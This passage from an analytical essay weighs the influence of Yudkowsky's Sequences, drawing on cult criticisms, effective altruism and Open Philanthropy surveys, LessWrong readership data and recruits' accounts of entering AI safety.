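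The charge has returned in recent years as the community has grown. *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion* (2025) describes people meeting every Tuesday evening to read and discuss the Sequences, "almost like a Bible study". University seminars also meet weekly to discuss a set text, so the comparison depends on whether people feel free to disagree with the text. Tom Chivers, who wrote a book about the rationalists, thinks they do. In UnHerd, he rejected the idea that the Sequences are their holy scripture and praised the community as a place where people can argue calmly and in good faith.

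Ozy Brennan, a member of the community, makes a more careful version of the charge in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025). Brennan interviewed ten people associated with small groups on the community's edges, some of which had become badly dysfunctional, and reports that several interviewees said the Sequences "create the raw material for a cult". Brennan thinks the essays implicitly promise that readers can learn an art of thinking that will solve their problems and give them a part in shaping humanity's future. Some people come to the community wanting an authority who will improve their minds and then give them a role in saving the world.

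Brennan also explains how teaching people to think for themselves can lead them to defer to others. Readers learn that experts and institutions are often wrong, and then discover that they can't do better on their own. Some then look for a person who seems more reliable than the experts. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor told Brennan that such people "do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities".

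This could happen whether or not Yudkowsky wanted it, and Brennan doesn't think he did. Brennan says Yudkowsky shows little interest in running a cult, surrounds himself with people who disagree with him and has kept his distance from efforts to build the community. That distance is hard to reconcile with his founding LessWrong, but it fits his wish in 2013 to hand community building to others. The ten interviews were mostly about groups that had gone wrong, so they can't show how common deference is among readers in general. Brennan calls the community as a whole "remarkably functional".

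The habit of answering critics by pointing to the Sequences has lasted. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that people worried about AI have no standard argument and no single text for critics to answer. That counts against the idea that everyone in AI safety treats the Sequences as scripture. But when the essay appeared on the EA Forum, a commenter replied that "Eliezer anticipated in the sequences" the demand for empirical evidence. The commenter may be right, but anticipating the demand doesn't show that it is unreasonable.

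## What effect the Sequences had on AI safety

In 2011 Shulman told LessWrong readers that Yudkowsky had been blogging partly to recruit a team. One reader, apparently the cryptographer Wei Dai, asked whether it had worked. He pointed out that after several years the blogs had not brought the institute "even a single full-time FAI researcher". He thought a few people were almost certainly doing more and better research on Friendly AI than they would have without the Sequences, but he wanted to know whether this was the beginning of a snowball effect or whether the blogs had already done about as much as they could.

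Shulman replied that more and more talented people in mathematics and computer science were showing interest, and that some had started PhDs in AI. He said the problem was that the institute didn't have much of a research team for them to join. He was confident that, with enough money, the institute could build a competent team from people he already knew. He was less sure it could attract a large share of the world's best scientists, as the Manhattan Project had with its 21 past or future Nobel laureates.

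This explanation is reasonable but convenient, since the first few recruits would have been the team. Shulman also didn't say how many of these people had come through the blogs. Muehlhauser's announcement a year later that the institute could concentrate on research suggests that the pool existed, though he was asking for donations at the time. Yudkowsky's remark to Baez that the institute grew faster once he had explained the basics doesn't settle the matter, because an institute can gain donors without gaining researchers.

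Dai himself gave the best example of success. He said LessWrong's discussions of decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose between actions, had made significant progress and created a pool of interested people, some of whom became the institute's research associates. Yudkowsky thought decision theory mattered for Friendly AI. Muehlhauser thought the subject attracted people because they could see results, but another participant said the results were so tenuous that they mostly clarified the problem. Even so, the site had produced some of the technical collaborators Yudkowsky wanted, although they gathered around later discussions and not necessarily the original essays.

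### How people found effective altruism

Much of the later evidence comes from surveys of effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. Many of them work on AI safety or donate to it, but many others care mainly about poverty or animals.

*The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, by Hurford, Reese and colleagues, asked people in May 2014 where they had first heard of the movement. Of the 813 who described themselves as effective altruists, 255 chose LessWrong, which is the source of the 31 percent figure that circulates online. Friends came second with 119. A later analysis gives LessWrong 39 percent for the same year, which is what you get if you leave out the 160 people who chose "Other" or didn't answer.

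Both figures are probably too high. Hurford and colleagues shared the survey on LessWrong but not on the websites of several other organizations that introduce people to effective altruism, and more people reached it from LessWrong than from anywhere else. Only 332 of the 813 said they supported work on AI risk, compared with 579 for poverty, so some of the people who came through LessWrong must have taken up other causes, as Yudkowsky had said he expected.

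LessWrong's share then fell. In a 2019 survey run by the research organization Rethink Priorities, 9.6 percent of the 2,137 people who said where they first heard about effective altruism chose LessWrong. By 2024 its share was lower, and 16 percent chose 80,000 Hours, an organization that gives career advice. Among 220 people in the 2024 survey who gave details of a book, article or blog post that introduced them to the movement, about 4 percent named Yudkowsky and 35 percent named the philosopher Peter Singer.

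About 205 people chose LessWrong in 2019, not many fewer than in 2014, but its share fell because other routes had brought in far more. LessWrong was also a more common route for people concerned about AI than for effective altruists in general. In a survey from about 2018, 26 percent of those who supported work on AI and the long-term future had first heard of effective altruism on LessWrong, compared with 12 percent of the whole sample.

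These surveys can't measure the effect of the Sequences separately, because a person who chose "LessWrong" might have read a few recent posts and none of Yudkowsky's essays. Someone who read the Sequences after hearing of effective altruism from a friend would have given the friend as their answer.

### What people working on long-term risks said had helped them

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that Karnofsky helped to found, ran a better survey for this purpose between September and November 2020. Its staff asked advisers to recommend people whose careers seemed especially valuable for humanity's long-term future. The people they recommended included those who worked or planned to work on AI, biological risks or building the effective altruism community, so the survey wasn't limited to AI safety researchers. Of the 242 people invited, 217 completed it, an unusually high response rate for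 a survey that probably took about three hours.

The staff gave respondents a list of 34 organizations, written works and places for discussion, and asked of each, "How did this influence affect you?" The answers ranged from "Hindered my positive impact a lot" to "Helped me a lot to have positive impact". "Helped a lot" was worth ten points, "helped" three and "slightly helped" one, with matching negative scores for hindrance. One person whom the Sequences had helped a lot would count as much as ten whom they had helped slightly.

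The staff also asked people to name the three items on the list that had helped them most. Before showing anyone the list, they had asked an open question about what in their lives had most increased the good they expected to do, which allowed answers such as a supportive family. Rose, in *Introduction & Takeaways*, names seven influences that did well however the staff measured them:

- 80,000 Hours
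- the Centre for Effective Altruism
- local and university effective altruism groups
- the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed
- Bostrom's works
- Yudkowsky's works
- Singer's works

LessWrong was in a second tier, along with OpenAI and the Center for Applied Rationality, because its score varied more from one measure to another. The staff had asked respondents to count the Sequences and Yudkowsky's other writing separately from LessWrong, so his writing did well without credit for the site's discussions or its other authors. But it is impossible to tell how much of the credit belongs to the Sequences and how much to *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, the long fan fiction he began in 2010.

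No item received more than 10 percent of the points, and all the written works together received 20 to 30 percent of the credit respondents gave to listed items. Personal contact was the most common route in Open Philanthropy's breakdown of how people first encountered these ideas. LessWrong and the fan fiction accounted for a somewhat larger share than in the 2020 survey of effective altruists in general.

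Such sorting involves judgment. If a friend recommended the Sequences to someone who then read them, the staff credited the Sequences rather than the friend. That seems fair, but the reader might never have found the essays without the friend.

People are also unreliable judges of what influenced them. In a sample of 50 responses, Open Philanthropy found that about a fifth of people named one organization, work or discussion site among the most important factors in their lives, then ranked a different one above it when they saw a list. The list may have reminded some people of something they had forgotten, while others may have answered the easier question of which organizations they liked.

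The sample probably favored influences close to the community, because the advisers chose people they knew and some of them worked for organizations on the list. But the staff were looking for people who had become prominent since mid-2017, and most of the effects they recorded probably happened between 2015 and 2018. They would therefore have missed many of the people who read the Sequences as Yudkowsky was writing them, whom one would expect the essays to have affected most directly.

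It is harder still to work out what would have happened without the Sequences. Suppose 40 out of 100 researchers credit the Sequences with bringing them into the field, but 30 of the 40 would have come a year or two later after reading Bostrom. The Sequences would then have added ten researchers and brought the other 30 in sooner. Nobody knows the real numbers. By 2020, people could certainly have found the field in other ways. Several of Open Philanthropy's respondents first met these ideas on *Wait But Why*, a popular blog whose post about superintelligence drew on Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. There were far fewer alternatives in 2009, so the Sequences probably made more difference to early recruits than to later ones. Bostrom had written for Overcoming Bias, and without Yudkowsky some of the later alternatives might have been less popular or might not have existed.

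### How many people read them

In LessWrong's surveys of its users, respondents at least report how much of the Sequences they have read.

| Amount of the Sequences read | 2011 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All or nearly all | 253 (23%) | 211 (38%) |
| About three quarters | 167 (15%) | 58 (11%) |
| About half | 169 (16%) | 59 (11%) |
| About a quarter | 170 (16%) | 52 (9%) |
| A little, or only selected highlights | 234 (21%) | 121 (22%) |
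| None | 89 (8%) | 51 (9%) |

The categories at the lower end differ slightly between the two years. The main change is that a larger share of respondents had read nearly all of the Sequences in 2023, although only 558 people took part that year, about half as many as in 2011. People who answer a long survey about a website are likely to be among its keenest users, so the 2023 figure of 38 percent may not hold for LessWrong's readers as a whole. But new people clearly kept reading the essays long after 2009. In the 2023 survey, 211 people said they had read nearly all of them, while only 41 said they had been around since the Overcoming Bias days.

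Many of these readers came to the essays through fiction. When the organizer asked in 2023 how people had found LessWrong, the most common answer was *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, given by 149 people (29 percent). Newcomers were still finding the site through the story in 2024, nine years after Yudkowsky finished it. For these people, the Sequences may have deepened an interest that began with the story.

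In 2023, 82 respondents, or 16 percent, said they worked in or studied AI. The survey didn't distinguish between people trying to make AI safe and people trying to make it more capable, and the published totals don't show whether those 82 had read the essays.

### Two routes to the same subject

Individual accounts can show how the essays affected a person, which the totals can't. Muehlhauser has said that his blog about atheism led to an interest in rationality, which led him to LessWrong in about 2010. There he read Good's paragraph about an intelligence explosion. It made a strong impression on him because it seemed to follow from things he already believed, and he accepted it after a week of looking for counterarguments. He had not yet read Yudkowsky's essays on why human values are complex, but David Hume and the psychologist Joshua Greene had already convinced him that an AI would not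 share our values by default. By the end of 2011 he was running the institute.

Muehlhauser is one of LessWrong's most important recruits, and his story only partly supports the common account. He found the argument on the site, but he had done much of the preparation elsewhere, and with that background one paragraph was enough to convince him.

Karnofsky recalls that people he met introduced him and his colleagues to the possible dangers of advanced AI, and to Yudkowsky's views in particular. He found the subject fascinating and accepted early on that extremely powerful AI was possible in principle and that nothing guaranteed it would share human values. But reading most of the Sequences did not persuade him, and in 2012 he still rejected the institute's case. His later change of mind probably mattered more to the field than that of any one researcher, because he became one of the people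 who decided how much money AI safety received.

Neither man is typical, and people who found the essays boring or off-putting seldom write about not entering the field. Open Philanthropy's survey has the same weakness, as Rose acknowledges, because it consists mainly of success stories.

### Whether readers reasoned better about AI

In 2011, Muehlhauser was reluctant to discuss the institute's plans with LessWrong users, who should have been ready for that discussion if the essays had taught them the basics that Yudkowsky thought people lacked. When Dai urged him to explain the institute's strategy publicly, Muehlhauser answered that people without enough background would think he sounded crazy. He said he worried about this even with LessWrong users, most of whom understood the issues far less well than people who worked on them. Anna Salamon, who also wrote about the institute's strategy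 in the thread, said that when she had made similar excuses, her real reason had been to avoid alienating people and starting conflicts.

The same thread contains some very good reasoning about AI. Dai worried that the institute might prove a design safe and then discover that the proof or the definition of "safe" was wrong. He said cryptographers still made both kinds of mistake after decades of practice, and thought Friendliness would be harder to define and test than security. The discussion persuaded another user to start studying cryptography. Yudkowsky had hoped for this kind of discussion, but Dai's argument came from his knowledge of cryptography, so it is better evidence that LessWrong attracted good thinkers than that the Sequences produced them.

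LessWrong's 2024 survey included a small consistency test. The organizer asked four questions about how much people valued different things, including extra IQ points, arranged so that the answers formed a loop. Suppose someone would trade one concert ticket for two books, and one book for $20. They should then value the ticket at about $40. If they would sell it for $25, a trader could buy the ticket, swap it for two books and sell the books back for $40, making $15 at their expense. Many respondents' answers were inconsistent, and one respondent admitted that the results reflected poorly on the group. Others pointed out that a few extreme answers distorted the results, and that a second unit of something is often worth less than the first.

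Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether these people did better or worse than others would have. Even a good result would not have shown whether the essays taught them to be consistent or appealed to people who already were. It would also have been weak evidence of how well they reason about AI, where the hard part is judging what future systems will do.

### Effects that Yudkowsky did not want

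Open Philanthropy's survey found that items associated with the rationalists drew negative reactions more often than other items did, even when they had helped respondents a lot overall. This wasn't true of every rationalist item, and the published results don't give a separate figure for Yudkowsky's writing. The respondents who reacted negatively had stayed involved despite their dislike. Anyone who gave up on AI safety because of the rationalists would probably not have been invited to take the survey.

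A more serious possibility is that getting people interested in powerful AI helped create the danger. Dai raised this in 2011 by asking how talented a team had to be before its attempt to build a Friendly AI would do more good than harm. A less than perfect team might accidentally build an unfriendly AI, leak discoveries that helped others build one, or start an arms race. Shulman called the concern reasonable and said talent made both good and bad outcomes more likely. He would give more weight to how well people reasoned, what motivated them and whether they would abandon a design they couldn't show to be safe. On this view, the lessons in the Sequences mattered most as a safeguard against harm by the people they attracted.

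In February 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up artificial general intelligence. Altman credited him with getting many people interested in it, helping the AI company DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took the goal seriously, and being critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman had a motive to say this, since Yudkowsky was one of OpenAI's harshest critics. The post also reads partly as teasing, but Altman was well placed to know why his own company began.

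His remark was about Yudkowsky's influence in general and didn't mention the Sequences. At least one of his examples has little to do with them, because DeepMind's founders met their early investor Peter Thiel through the institute's Singularity Summit. Yudkowsky had been promoting the idea of smarter-than-human AI for years before he began the essays, so someone at an AI company who credits him with their interest may be remembering a talk, a conversation or a mailing list from that earlier period.
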